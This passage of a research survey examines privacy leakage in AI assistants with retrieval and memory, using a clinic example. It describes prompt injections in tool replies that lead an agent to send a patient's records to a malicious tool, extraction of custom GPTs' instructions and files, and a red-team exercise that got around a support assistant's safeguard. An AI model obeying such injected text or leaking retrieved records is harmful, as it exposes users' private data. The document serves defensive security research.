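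The calculation overstates the evidence from the tests, because the attempts were not really independent. Three hundred similar probes go through the same code, so a filter that handles one correctly will almost certainly handle the rest. A fault is more likely to be in code the probes never reached, such as an old search function that nobody connected to the filter. Deliberately breaking the code, as in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, is a better way to look for such faults than sending more similar probes.

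Few of the attackers adapted to the system's responses. Arceo and Narsing used prepared probes, and nobody has tested their filtered system against the adaptive attacks that extracted the contents of small shared datastores. Zhou, Feng and Yang included several of those attacks, but limited at least two of them to five rounds each and gave them no private documents to find. Adapting shouldn't help an attacker against a filter that works, but it could help them look for a tool or search function that skips the filter. These tests gave attackers no opportunity to do that.

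The small synthetic stores also leave out much of what makes access control hard in practice. Each document in Arceo and Narsing's test had one owner and a correct label, and a simple stand-in for a login system matched every user to the right tenant. The experiment didn't include users changing jobs or sharing files. It shows that the filter works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they would fail in a hospital with thousands of staff.

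Most of the researchers were also testing systems they had designed themselves. Arceo and Narsing work at Red Hat and ran their experiment on OGX, the open-source software in which they had implemented their design. Designers tend to test for failures they have already thought of. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the large gap between filtered and unfiltered search is what the isolation rule predicts. Independent benchmarks could help, though many don't test for leaks between users. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, describes an earlier test of role-based access in which all the agents worked for one person, so no such leak was possible.

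The zeros also apply only to filters with fixed rules. Some systems infer from the user's words what the user may see, and *Protection Is Not One Event* cites two that did worse. An AI-driven role filter was right on 85% of 389 queries and scored lower overall than a simple static filter. The share of relevant cases caught by a company's confidentiality filter fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. With filters like these, an attacker can again gain something by rewording the question.

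## Experiments that recover data despite isolation

Most tests of isolated stores recovered no data, but the attackers mostly tried to extract another user's data through the search. Two studies from 2026 test other routes, on the premise that isolation blocks this one. In one, the data leaves through a tool that the victim's own assistant calls. In the other, it leaves through the stored embeddings, with help from the company that hosts them.

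### A malicious tool in the patient's own session

Gao and colleagues study agents that keep a separate long-term memory for each user. According to their survey of vendors, ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers build into their own agents, keeps all users' memories in one database and separates them with a filter. Under either arrangement, a user's queries search only that user's memory, and Gao and colleagues agree that those queries can't extract anything from another user's memory.

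Their attacker is the developer of a tool like the booking service from the first section. The attack runs inside Brandt's own session, so an authorisation filter permits every search. The developer controls the tool's replies, but can't see the language model, the operator's instructions or Brandt's memory, and doesn't know in advance what the memory contains. Once Brandt uses the tool, prompt injections in its replies lead the agent to look up more of Brandt's records and send them to the tool.

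To measure the damage, the researchers filled a memory with 200 medical dialogues from HealthCareMagic and ran the agent on GPT-5 mini. They counted the share of the 200 records that reached the tool:

| How the patient used the tool | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| Once, then other questions in the same conversation | 14.0% |
| Five times, with other questions in between | 25.0% |
| 20 times, with other questions in between | 47.0% |
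| 200 times | 80.0% |
| Once, then 200 ordinary questions in new conversations | 76.5% |

Gao and colleagues treat the 80.0%, which represents unlimited use of the tool, as an upper bound. The memory was small, and 200 uses gave the tool enough chances to fetch every record many times over. A patient is more likely to use a booking tool 20 times than 200. The result in the table's last row is more worrying, because the exposure can continue after the conversation in which the patient used the tool. That result depended on what the patient asked afterwards and fell to 42.0% in the least favourable case.

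The choice of model made a modest difference. With unlimited use, the tool recovered 75.5% of the records from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% from one running on DeepSeek. A memory system that summarises records and controls what it retrieves leaked somewhat less, at 55.0%. The researchers also set up their own agents on the commercial platforms Dify and Coze, using test data instead of real users' memories, and recovered between 29.5% and 67.5%.

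A user could notice the attack, because only 61.5% of requests in the 200-use test got a proper answer and the rest ended in an error. An attentive patient might stop using such a tool, but many people would probably just try again. If the tool requires users to sign in, its developer can link the stolen records to named people.

### Defences at the point where data leaves

Gao and colleagues tested two defences with unlimited use of the tool. Response filtering has a second language model check the tool's replies for injected instructions and neutralise them. Prompt hardening instructs the agent not to transmit private data. The table also includes RAG-Thief, an older attack on shared datastores that the researchers adapted to work through a tool.

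| Defence | Gao and colleagues' attack | RAG-Thief, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Response filtering | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Prompt hardening | 32.5% | 1.5% |

Prompt hardening stopped RAG-Thief almost completely, but a third of the memory still leaked when Gao and colleagues optimised their injected text to get past safeguards written in ordinary language. Testing only against RAG-Thief would therefore overstate the protection. Both defences, like the query detectors for shared datastores, depend on a language model reacting correctly to the attacker's wording.

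Gao and colleagues therefore recommend isolating tools as well as users. The platform would classify each record by sensitivity and send each tool only the records within its scope, regardless of what the tool's replies contain. A booking tool might get Brandt's name and preferred times but no medical notes. They did not test this. It would depend on correct sensitivity labels, and Thornton and colleagues found that language models often assign the wrong ones. It also would not stop a malicious pharmacy tool from keeping the prescriptions it must receive to work.

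A similar check has worked well against a milder problem, in which agents send tools more personal data than a task requires, with no attacker involved. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, gave four models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Their software checks each value the agent is about to send for where it came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, withholds it or asks the user.

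In standard tasks without protection, the models silently released 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about. In high-risk tasks, they released 76%. With the software, these rates fell to 9% and 6%, and the agents still completed 97% of the tasks when the user approved every necessary request. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut releases at least as much, but task success fell to between 48% and 87%, depending on the model and the type of task. The study didn't test tools designed to extract records, so these figures don't predict how well the software would work against them.

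Data can also leak through email. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou describe a proof of concept with Google's Gemini in which remembered personal details reached outside email recipients at a rate of 31.9%.

Information-flow control is a more general way to enforce permitted flows like those Siu and colleagues define. It attaches labels to data and checks them before the data is sent anywhere. A policy in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the labels to check a message's recipients, much as Bhatt and colleagues propose. *APPA* (2026) applies such checks each time an agent calls a tool, and reports no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs on two sets of benchmark tasks. Utility in its experiments ranged from 64.2% to 91%, so the checks may keep some agents from doing a good deal of useful work.

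### Building the compartments into the embeddings

The other study concerns a different way of separating compartments. Some researchers change the embeddings so that a similarity search finds only permitted documents. This removes the need for an authorisation filter, which requires information about which documents each user may read.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) describes the general design. Documents under the same access policy share a secret transformation, which changes the list of numbers in each embedding. A trusted server holds the keys. It transforms each document's embedding before uploading it to an outside vector database, and it transforms each question's embedding with the key for the user's policy. The database compares the transformed lists without receiving a key. If each patient's file has its own policy, Adler's transformed question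 should be close to Adler's notes and far from Brandt's.

The study tests this design for four properties:

- **Policy isolation:** a question asked under one policy retrieves only that policy's documents.
- **Confidentiality of the vectors:** nobody can recover the original embedding from the transformed one.
- **Resistance to forged queries:** users can't construct a working query for a policy they don't have.
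- **Hidden policy membership:** someone who sees the database can't tell which vectors belong to the same policy.

In one version of the design, isolation follows from simple algebra. Let *q* and *d* be the original embeddings of a question and a document, both of length 1. The server rotates each embedding, which keeps its length, and appends an anchor multiplied by a weight M. The anchor is a list of numbers that identifies the policy. It has length 1 and is at right angles to every other policy's anchor, so the transformed vectors all have length √(1 + M²).

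If the question and document belong to the same policy, they have the same rotation and anchor. The rotation leaves their similarity unchanged and the anchors add M², so

sim(same policy) = (*q* · *d* + M²) / (1 + M²)

If they belong to different policies with rotations R and R′, the anchors contribute nothing:

sim(other policy) = (R*q* · R′*d*) / (1 + M²)

The product of two lists of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. The first numerator is therefore at least M² − 1 and the second is at most 1. Every document under the user's own policy ranks above every other document, whatever they contain, if

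M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2

This example uses Adler's question about metformin, with M² = 3 and, for simplicity, the same rotation for all patients. Brandt's note had the highest similarity, at 0.83, but now scores 0.83/4, or about 0.21. Adler's two notes score (0.74 + 3)/4 = 0.935 and (0.66 + 3)/4 = 0.915, so they take both places.

This guarantee covers only the order of results, so a low-ranking document can still be returned if there are places left. Adler has only two chunks, so if the clinic's system fetched four, the other two would come from Brandt's and Costa's notes. Nouyep and colleagues' experiment could not show this problem, because each policy had 400 documents and each search returned ten. A minimum score would solve it. With M² = 3, a cutoff between 0.25 and 0.5 would work, because other patients' notes can't score above 0.25 and Adler's own can't score below 0.5.

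A very large weight M causes a different problem, because the formula divides the difference between any two of Adler's notes by 1 + M², and the result can be too small for the computer to register. One published program uses a weight of a billion, which works with the distance measure it was written for. When Nouyep and colleagues used that weight with cosine similarity, isolation still held, but recall at ten fell to 0.02.

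Random rotations can also separate policies without the anchor. If each policy has its own random rotation, the similarity between documents under different policies is usually close to zero, with typical deviations of about 1/√*n* for embeddings of *n* numbers, or roughly 0.05 for 384 numbers. This separates policies very reliably in practice, but not with the certainty that the anchor provides.

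### Only isolation held

Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods, and a combination of two of them, using the original authors' code. One was *Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), designed for organisations that search each other's data without fully trusting each other. Another used anchors, and the third encrypted embeddings in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them.

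The researchers tested isolation by dividing 3,600 medical documents among nine policies. With ordinary embeddings and no filter, every question returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of all retrieved chunks were forbidden. With the transformations, no retrieved chunks were forbidden, and recall of permitted documents rose from 0.28 to 0.44, the same as with a filter that runs before ranking.

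The other three properties failed for every method:

| Property | Result | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Policy isolation | Held | A normal login under another policy |
| Confidentiality of the vectors | Failed | 200 to 400 aligned pairs |
| Resistance to forged queries | Failed | 200 to 1,800 aligned pairs and direct access to the search |
| Hidden policy membership | Failed | Only the stored vectors |

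An aligned pair is a document's original embedding together with its transformed version. With enough pairs, an attacker can estimate the secret transformation and then reverse it or apply it to a new question. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least eight of its ten search results matched those the true transformation would give. They didn't try to turn the recovered embeddings back into text, though other researchers have done this with ordinary embeddings.

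These attacks need a powerful adversary. Nouyep and colleagues assume that a legitimate user with access to one policy colludes with the database provider to get pairs of original and transformed embeddings from another. The provider can supply only the transformed embeddings. The attackers can compute the originals with the public embedding model, but only from the documents' text, so they must already know some of the documents they are not supposed to read. They must also send any forged query straight to the database, bypassing the trusted server. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of how much protection remains once someone has such pairs, and don't claim that attackers can usually get them.

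The risk therefore depends partly on the size of the compartment. The target in this test held 3,500 chunks, so 300 pairs covered about 9% of it and exposed the rest. Brandt's file has two chunks, too few to yield 300 pairs. A hospital department with thousands of documents, including standard letters that many people have seen, would be much more exposed.

The method with anchors is weaker in this respect because it uses the same rotation for every policy. Attackers can learn the rotation from documents under their own policy and need only one pair from the target's policy. Attacking this method took 200 to 300 pairs for all three embedding models, while forging queries against the other methods took more pairs as the embeddings got longer.

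A few hundred pairs is not a safe limit either. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) tested a store in which each region of the embedding space has its own secret rotation, and found no number of pairs below which the data was secure. In one experiment, hiding the key greatly reduced how much text an attacker could reconstruct, but the attacker regained much of that ability with eight known pairs and a larger unprotected part of each embedding.

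Finding out which vectors belong together was far easier, because the provider only had to sort the stored vectors into groups and needed no collusion. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match with the true policies, the groups scored between 0.97 and 1.00, compared with 0.00 for ordinary embeddings. The transformation that keeps Adler's question away from Brandt's notes also makes each patient's notes similar to one another and different from everyone else's. The comparison is a little unfair to the transformed stores, because a filtered store usually keeps an ownership label beside each embedding, which the provider can read.

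A provider can learn something about the records it stores even when they are well encrypted. In the attack described in *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the server sees only which encrypted records each search returns. Records that often appear together are probably about the same subject. Knowing the categories of 1% of the records, the researchers inferred the categories of the rest with an average accuracy between 27.8% and 84.3%, depending on the dataset. A provider could use this method to learn that certain patients' notes concern addiction without decrypting them.

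Few operators face these exact problems today. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors encrypt disks and network connections, but their databases work with ordinary embeddings. A provider with access to those embeddings needs no pairs. A clinic worried about its host would therefore still benefit from a transformation that an attacker can learn, as long as the clinic doesn't treat it as encryption. Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys regularly and having the trusted server authenticate each query, but they tested neither measure.

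### Whether isolation promised more

A vendor could reply that neither attack breaks isolation. Adler never retrieves Brandt's records in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and the transformed stores returned no forbidden document to an ordinary query. On this view, the studies fault isolation for leaks it was not meant to prevent.

The reply is a fair reading of what the memory product vendors promise. Weaviate, a vector database vendor, states in its documentation that a query for one user never returns another user's memories. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* describes identifiers that prevent data from mixing between users. The attack violates neither promise. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* discloses that relevant memories may go to an app the user has connected.

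But these promises cover only one route, from one user's query to another user's records. Confidentiality requires that the records not reach an unauthorised person by any route. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. A clinic that tells its patients their files are private has promised confidentiality, and it can't keep that promise through isolation alone once its assistant can call outside tools.

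The reply is weaker for Trans-RAG, because the attack achieves something Liu and colleagues set out to prevent. They wanted to stop attackers from reconstructing the original vectors, inferring how different organisations' data relate, and querying effectively without authorisation. In their own test of unauthorised queries, an attacker searched another organisation's data with the wrong key, and search quality fell by about 91%, to the level of random results. Nouyep and colleagues' attacker first learns the right transformation, and then the queries work. Liu and colleagues had left collusion between organisations to future work, so this attacker is stronger than their design assumed.

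## Experiments with storing derived data instead of documents

If a clinic keeps its notes in a separate records system and gives the assistant only tags derived from them, an attacker can extract less through a query that gets past the filter or a malicious tool in the patient's own session.

Tags such as "diabetes; metformin stopped; kidney function reduced" omit any phone number, employer or trouble at home that Brandt's note mentions, but they keep the facts Brandt would probably least want Adler to read.

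A literature search found no published extraction attack on a datastore that holds only derived tags. Researchers have tested several related formats, including triplets, graphs, documents with aliases in place of private values, and anonymised text. Some remove a person's identity but keep the facts, while others keep both and remove only the original wording.

### Triplets pack private facts into fewer words

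In the 2026 benchmark, triplets gave attackers more private information per retrieved token than whole dialogues or emails did. Qi and colleagues used this measure because one email can yield many triplets, so counting the recovered pieces would have made the comparison unfair. They instead counted distinct private details and divided by the amount of text retrieved:

score = private details retrieved / tokens retrieved

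Suppose one of Brandt's notes has 60 tokens and three private details, so its score is 3/60, or 0.05. If three triplets hold the same details in 15 tokens, the score quadruples to 3/15, or 0.2, even though the attacker learns the same three things.

The effect depends on how much the system fetches. If it returns two items per question whatever their length, two triplets reveal fewer details than two notes, and the attacker has to ask more questions. If the builder instead fetches enough triplets to fill the space the notes took up in the prompt, each question can reveal four times as many details as before. Builders have good reason to do this, because two triplets are seldom enough for a useful answer.

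### Graphs leak the descriptions written for them

Graph-based systems join such triplets into a network. Software extracts the people, drugs, companies and other items that the documents mention, links related ones, and usually writes a short description of each. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked two such systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG, and an ordinary RAG system for comparison. (Trans-RAG's first author is a different Liu.)

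They sent each system 250 queries about particular diseases or personal details. For each query, they measured the share of retrieved items and relations that appeared in the answer, then averaged the shares. The ranges below cover three language models:

| Data | System | Items leaked | Relations leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | Ordinary RAG | 23–24% | 13–14% |
| Medical dialogues | GraphRAG | 40–69% | 34–72% |
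| Medical dialogues | LightRAG | 26–41% | 28–34% |
| Emails | Ordinary RAG | 7–10% | 3–6% |
| Emails | GraphRAG | 52–74% | 41–74% |
| Emails | LightRAG | 50–61% | 44–60% |

These figures are shares of what the system retrieved, so they don't show how much of the graph the attacker extracted. In a separate count, the attack on GraphRAG's medical graph had extracted about 5% of all items after 50 queries and more than 27% after 250.

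GraphRAG leaked between 542 and 727 private details, such as phone numbers and addresses, from the emails, while ordinary RAG leaked about 50. On the medical dialogues, however, queries about particular diseases succeeded about as often with all three systems.

Most of the copied text came from the graph's own descriptions. In the medical test with the model Qwen-Turbo, GraphRAG's answers repeated 5,350 passages of at least 20 tokens, and only two of them came from the original dialogues. A clinic that replaced its notes with such a graph would have leaked the same facts in different words.

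Liu and colleagues conclude that graph-based systems leak less source text than ordinary RAG. Their targeted tests are weak evidence for this, because the ordinary system repeated no long passages either. They sent it the same request as the graph systems, and that request may not suit a datastore of plain text. An indirect comparison with results from Zeng and colleagues is better evidence, although the language models differed. Zeng and colleagues sent ordinary systems a request to copy text, and about 46% of queries drew long passages from the same two datasets. The graph systems repeated long passages of source text in at most six of 250 queries.

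GraphRAG leaked about 1% of the retrieved items when given a generic request to repeat the retrieved text, but 69% on the medical data and 74% on the emails when the request was adapted to the graph. A builder who tested a graph only with attacks designed for documents might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Instructions to protect private data lowered leakage only slightly. Summarising the retrieved material worked against untargeted attacks but not against targeted ones, where it sometimes increased leakage. A summary keeps what is most relevant to the question, which in a targeted attack is what the attacker wants.

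Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to graphs of bare triplets, since their graphs also held descriptions and links to the source text. Tags, like bare triplets, lack both, so they give the model no long passages to copy, but a single word can still reveal a diagnosis.

### Aliases for values the model doesn't need to read

An assistant can do some tasks that require a private value without reading the value. For example, it can pass on a passport number to book a flight. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such tasks, with 500 documents from areas such as medicine, payroll and tax. Each document comes with a request that requires the model to use a private value in a tool, and a separate question that asks for the same value directly.

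Of the 22 models tested without special protection, every one that completed more than 60% of the tasks also revealed the requested value in more than 73% of cases. Instructions to protect private values reduced the leaks, but the models then completed fewer tasks.

Moon and colleagues argue that no instruction or training can remove the risk completely. Language models choose each token by assigning probabilities to all possible ones, and none of these probabilities is exactly zero. If every position in an attack of length *N* has at least a probability ε of triggering a leak, then

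P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*

With ε = 1%, an attack of length 300 succeeds at least 95% of the time. With ε at one in a billion, the same formula gives a minimum success rate of only 0.00003%. The argument therefore shows that instructions alone can't guarantee perfect protection, but a clinic could accept a small enough ε. The high leakage in the tests is a better reason to look for another method.

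The method replaces each private value with an alias before the model receives the document. A separate table, which the model can't read, stores the real values. The model passes the alias to the tool, and the tool looks up the real value when it runs. With exact masking, at least 90% of the direct questions failed to reveal the value on every model tested, and the models completed about as many tasks as they did without masking.

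Exact masking required correct labels for the private fields and the files the researchers had used to generate the document images. In a second version, software had to find the private fields in the finished images. In a third, a language model also had to judge which fields were private. Privacy and task completion both fell in these versions because the masks missed some private text and covered some harmless text. A clinic with years of scanned letters would have neither the labels nor the source files, as in the third version.

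The test also did not cover retrieval because the researchers gave each model the right document directly. If aliases replace the names in a datastore, a doctor's question about Brandt may no longer match Brandt's notes, so the system would need another way to find the notes.

Aliases would work well for Brandt's phone number, which the booking service needs and the model doesn't, but badly for "metformin", because the model can't explain a drug's risks without seeing its name.

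In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) keep all the data away from the model. Their software sends the model only a description of a table, such as the column names, the range of each numeric column and the categories in use. The model writes a program, which runs on the real data and shows the result to the user. In their example, the description of a table of 10,000 reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife takes up about 4 kilobytes, around 1/300 the size of the table.

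The description still includes real values, as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge. In a small clinic, the range of the age column would reveal the oldest patient's age, and a list of diagnoses would confirm that at least one patient had each of them. The design protects the data from the model and its provider, but not from the user. If Adler could ask for a program that lists every patient on metformin, the result would include Brandt, so the program needs the same access rules as any other query. The design also doesn't suit tasks that require reading free text, which include much of what a clinic would want to do with its notes.

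### Removing names and keeping facts

Unlike tags, anonymisation tries to keep the medical content and remove whatever identifies the patient. If Adler's question fetched an anonymised version of Brandt's note, Adler would learn that somebody had stopped taking metformin, but not who.

The simplest method generalises every sensitive detail, which can make the text nearly useless. Zhu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, try to generalise only the details that matter most for privacy. Their system, TRIP-RAG, gives each detail *e* a score:

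score(*e*) = α · risk(*e*) − β · relevance(*e*) − γ · change(*e*)

Risk is the estimated drop in the document's privacy risk when the software hides the detail. Relevance is how closely the detail matches the document's topic, and change is how much the document's embedding shifts without the detail. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term affects the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software replaces the detail with a general description.

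In one example, a 32-year-old man asks whether certain medicines would help him and his wife conceive. TRIP-RAG hides his age and sex but keeps the medicines, while full redaction hides the medicines too. Both versions leave the fertility problem visible.

Zhu and colleagues measured leakage with the extraction attack of Zeng and colleagues. To measure the cost, they compared the five documents retrieved from the altered datastore with the five that the original datastore returned for the same question. The retrieval figures here are for the BGE embedding model:

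| Version of the documents | Leakage, medical | Same documents retrieved, medical | Leakage, emails | Same documents retrieved, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 19% | 19% | 26% | 40% |
| Random substitutes for sensitive details | 21% | 45% | 48% | 55% |
| TRIP-RAG | 17% | 75% | 33% | 70% |
| All sensitive details generalised | not reported | 51% | not reported | 41% |

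TRIP-RAG preserved retrieval best, but on the emails, the overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers still fell from 0.69 to 0.48. It fell to 0.28 when the software generalised everything. Leakage under TRIP-RAG also remained substantial. Zhu and colleagues describe the protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but their leakage results don't include full anonymisation.

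The true leakage may also be higher than the table shows. The detection software missed some sensitive details in unusual positions, and the evaluation covered only the details it had found. A missed name would remain in the datastore, and extracting it would not be counted as a leak.

### Anonymising before or after the answer

A clinic could also leave its documents unchanged and remove private details from each finished answer. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compared the two options on 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. GPT-4o mini summarised each document and listed the private information in it. The same model then scored how much of the private information in the answers came from the original, from 0 (none) to 100 (all).

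These are the results for deleting names, dates, places and similar details. Overlap measures how closely the summary matches one made from the original document, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Documents | Leakage, deleted before | Leakage, deleted after | Overlap, deleted before | Overlap, deleted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Emails | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Court cases | 40 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

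Deleting the details from the stored documents gave better privacy on all three datasets but changed the summaries much more. Comparing the options by overlap with the original summary is a little unfair to this one, however. When the software edits the finished summary, it only removes a few words, so the overlap is bound to be high. A summary of an edited document may use quite different words and still be accurate.

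Replacing the details with invented ones gave the opposite result. Leakage scores were lower when the software changed the answers (11 for news, 18 for emails and 26 for court cases) than when it changed the documents (14, 30 and 34). Whether it is better to anonymise the documents or the answers therefore seems to depend on the method.

Bodea and colleagues did not run an extraction attack, and their scores cover only what appears in answers. If the clinic edited only its answers, an intruder who copied the database would still get the full originals. A malicious tool could also receive private details before the system writes its final answer. Deleting those details from the datastore protects against both, except for any the software misses.

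A more drastic option is to rewrite every document. In the benchmark, this lowered the generation scores more than summarising did, but Qi and colleagues tested rewriting only on the Harry Potter and Pokémon data, which contain nothing private. A rewrite that preserves a document's meaning might also preserve private details such as Brandt's diagnosis.

Anonymisation is more useful in a shared datastore than in separate compartments. If a compartment holds only one person's notes and is labelled as theirs, anyone who gets in knows whose notes they are, even if the text doesn't name them. Coarse tags would still help, because they limit the facts an intruder finds.

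### Embeddings of derived data

A system that searches tags by meaning needs an embedding of each tag list, and embeddings are also derived data. If the same database also holds the tags as plain text, the embeddings add little risk. They add more risk when a clinic keeps the text elsewhere and uploads only the embeddings to an outside host.

The short health-related prompts that Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed from embeddings were slightly longer than Brandt's three tags, which total 52 characters. Tag lists may therefore be easier to reconstruct than full notes, though this is an inference from their length, not a test result. A clinic could avoid the problem by giving up search by meaning. An ordinary database can find every record tagged "diabetes" without storing embeddings, but it would not connect "diabetes" with "high blood sugar" unless somebody had listed them as related.

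Another approach is to blur the embeddings. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, multiply every stored embedding *d* and every question's embedding *q* by the same secret matrix of random numbers, R:

*d*′ = R*d* and *q*′ = R*q*

In the main setting, each shortened embedding has 100 numbers. The similarities between embeddings stay roughly the same, so the search still works. If the original similarity is *s* and the shortened embeddings have *k* numbers, the typical error in the similarity is about (1 − *s*²)/√*k*.

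The reported reductions in leakage are large. In an email datastore, the number of leaked personal details fell from 217 to 3. In a datastore of court cases, leakage fell from 21.3% to 2.1% with the model Qwen3-4B, while a score for answer quality fell only from 97 to 95. With a smaller Llama model, leakage fell from 37.9% to 2.2%, but answer quality fell much further, from 97 to 67.

Yao and colleagues attribute the drop in leakage to the small errors, which sometimes make the system choose a similar document instead of the best match, but it is hard to see why this would reduce leakage so much. The system still puts the original text of the chosen document into the prompt, so an attacker who wants any private document can use whichever one it chooses. A targeted question should usually work too. Brandt's note has a similarity of 0.83 to Adler's question, so with *k* = 100 the typical error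 is about 0.03. The next two notes score 0.74 and 0.69, and both would have to overtake Brandt's to push it out of the top two.

Another of their tests also suggests caution. Two adaptive attacks appeared to recover 30% and 37% of the chunks from a language model with no datastore, presumably because the model had learned the text in training. With the protected datastore attached, the figures were 3% and 0%. Protecting a datastore shouldn't remove what the model learned in training, so something other than the datastore's privacy must have affected the measurement.

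The experiments also exclude an attacker who can read the stored embeddings, so they don't test whether text can be reconstructed from them. Shortening an embedding discards information, which should make exact reconstruction harder. But the matrix is a fixed secret transformation, like the keyed ones that Nouyep and colleagues learned from a few hundred aligned pairs, so a clinic probably shouldn't rely on it against a dishonest host.

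### What an attack on tags would probably recover

Without a direct test, we can only infer the result of an attack on a tags-only datastore. It would probably be easy to get the model to reproduce the tags, because they are short and GraphRAG repeated between 40% and 74% of the retrieved items when the request suited the format.

An attacker could need fewer questions to copy short tags than to copy full notes. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 notes of 300 tokens each and its assistant reads two per question. Copying all the notes then takes at least 5,000 questions. If the builder replaces each note with 15 tokens of tags and still fills 600 tokens of the prompt, each question returns 40 records, and copying them all takes at least 250 questions. The builder can prevent this drop by returning only a few records per question, as long as the answers remain useful.

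Each stolen record would reveal less, as long as the clinic chose its tags from a fixed list. A tag with *m* possible values carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information, which is 4 bits for a list of 16 visit types and about 10 bits for a list of 1,000 diagnoses. Tags that a language model writes freely have no such limit and could include a name or a phone number. However, the number of bits is a poor guide to harm, because a yes-or-no tag for addiction carries at most one bit and could lead to a patient losing their job.

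The vaguest tags are the safest, but the assistant would be unable to answer some questions unless it opened the original note, as Feng and colleagues' system does. A user could then extract the note's full text by asking questions, so the clinic needs an authorisation filter on that lookup as well as on the tags.

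## What has been observed in deployed products

Researchers built nearly all the systems in the experiments so far. Commercial products often have extra safeguards, and outsiders can rarely see how they work. There is much less public evidence about these products, and most of it consists of one-off tests and flaws that a vendor has since fixed.

### Files behind custom GPTs

In March 2024, after testing open models in the laboratory, Qi and colleagues attacked GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people can customise and publish. A GPT's builder can upload files, which the GPT searches to answer users' questions.

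The request that had worked on the open models failed on the GPTs, which either returned nothing or declined. But the researchers easily got the GPTs to reveal their standing instructions, which showed how they searched their files, and adapted the request accordingly. They then tried it on 25 GPTs from OpenAI's store, in fields such as law, finance, medicine and cybersecurity. All 25 leaked text from their files, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. A query yielded about 750 words on average. The researchers didn't need to know what was in the files, because they had each GPT suggest questions about its own field.

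All 25 GPTs tested leaked data. If only 89% of all GPTs had been vulnerable, a random sample of 25 would have had about a 5% chance of producing this result, so the true share was probably higher. However, the study describes its selection both as random and as covering fields with sensitive data, so the sample may not represent GPTs in general.

The researchers sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs to find out how much text an attacker could collect. One was a public GPT based on the Harry Potter novels, from which they tried to reconstruct the first book. They built the other from the recent Wikipedia articles they had used in their laboratory tests.

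| Text | Length in words | Words recovered | Share recovered | New words per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | 77,000 | 32,134 | 41.7% | 321 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 | 50,448 | 3.2% | 504 |

The attack recovered a larger percentage of the book but more text from the Wikipedia articles. Most of the difference in percentages arises because the Wikipedia text was 20 times as long. The researchers could also ask about every chapter of the book, which helped them extract it. The model had probably been trained on the novels, which may have made them easier to copy. In the laboratory tests, Llama 2 models reproduced Harry Potter more closely than the new articles.

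The 3.2% figure is therefore the better guide to how much a stranger could extract from a large, unfamiliar archive with 100 queries. At 750 words per query, 100 queries would return about 75,000 words, or 4.8% of the articles, so the attack probably extracted much of what it could have.

These figures describe GPTs as they were in March 2024. OpenAI can change the model, the search tool or the safeguards without a GPT's builder doing anything, so the test is not evidence of what a current GPT would reveal.

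Per-entity isolation would not have prevented the leaks, because a builder uploads files so that every user's questions can draw on them. Every user has permission to search the files, and the builder can only hope that nobody copies them out. A clinic could reasonably publish a GPT with its opening hours and information leaflets, but not one with patients' notes. Qi and colleagues thought immediate harm unlikely because many datastores at the time held public material. They also suggested that authors could legitimately use the attack to check whether a system's datastore contains their books.

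### A support assistant that gave away its procedures

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the security company Quarkslab on November 26, describes a more recent red-team exercise, a simulated attack that a company commissions on its own systems. The exercise targeted a Quarkslab customer's support assistant in its pre-production environment, where a company tests software before release. Quarkslab does not name the customer and demonstrates the flaws on a mock-up of a health insurer's assistant.

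The assistant's standing instructions included a safeguard, and it refused to answer questions about itself. The testers' first 129 attempts all asked for information about it, and all failed. The testers then switched to requests that concerned only the form of the answer, and the second one worked.

The assistant then revealed which specialised agents it consisted of, how it called its tools and its safety classifier's result for a message. It also released retrieved documents, including internal procedures written for support staff. Once the testers had a request that worked, they could use a small script to collect the documents subject by subject, much as an attacker in the laboratory can solve the generation problem once and reuse the solution. The text of the assistant's standing instructions was the only thing the testers did not obtain in more than 200 attempts.

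El Yadini explains that a safeguard in the standing instructions checks the question but not the answer. These questions looked harmless, and the mock-up passed the model's answers directly to the user. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, the open-source framework the assistant ran on.

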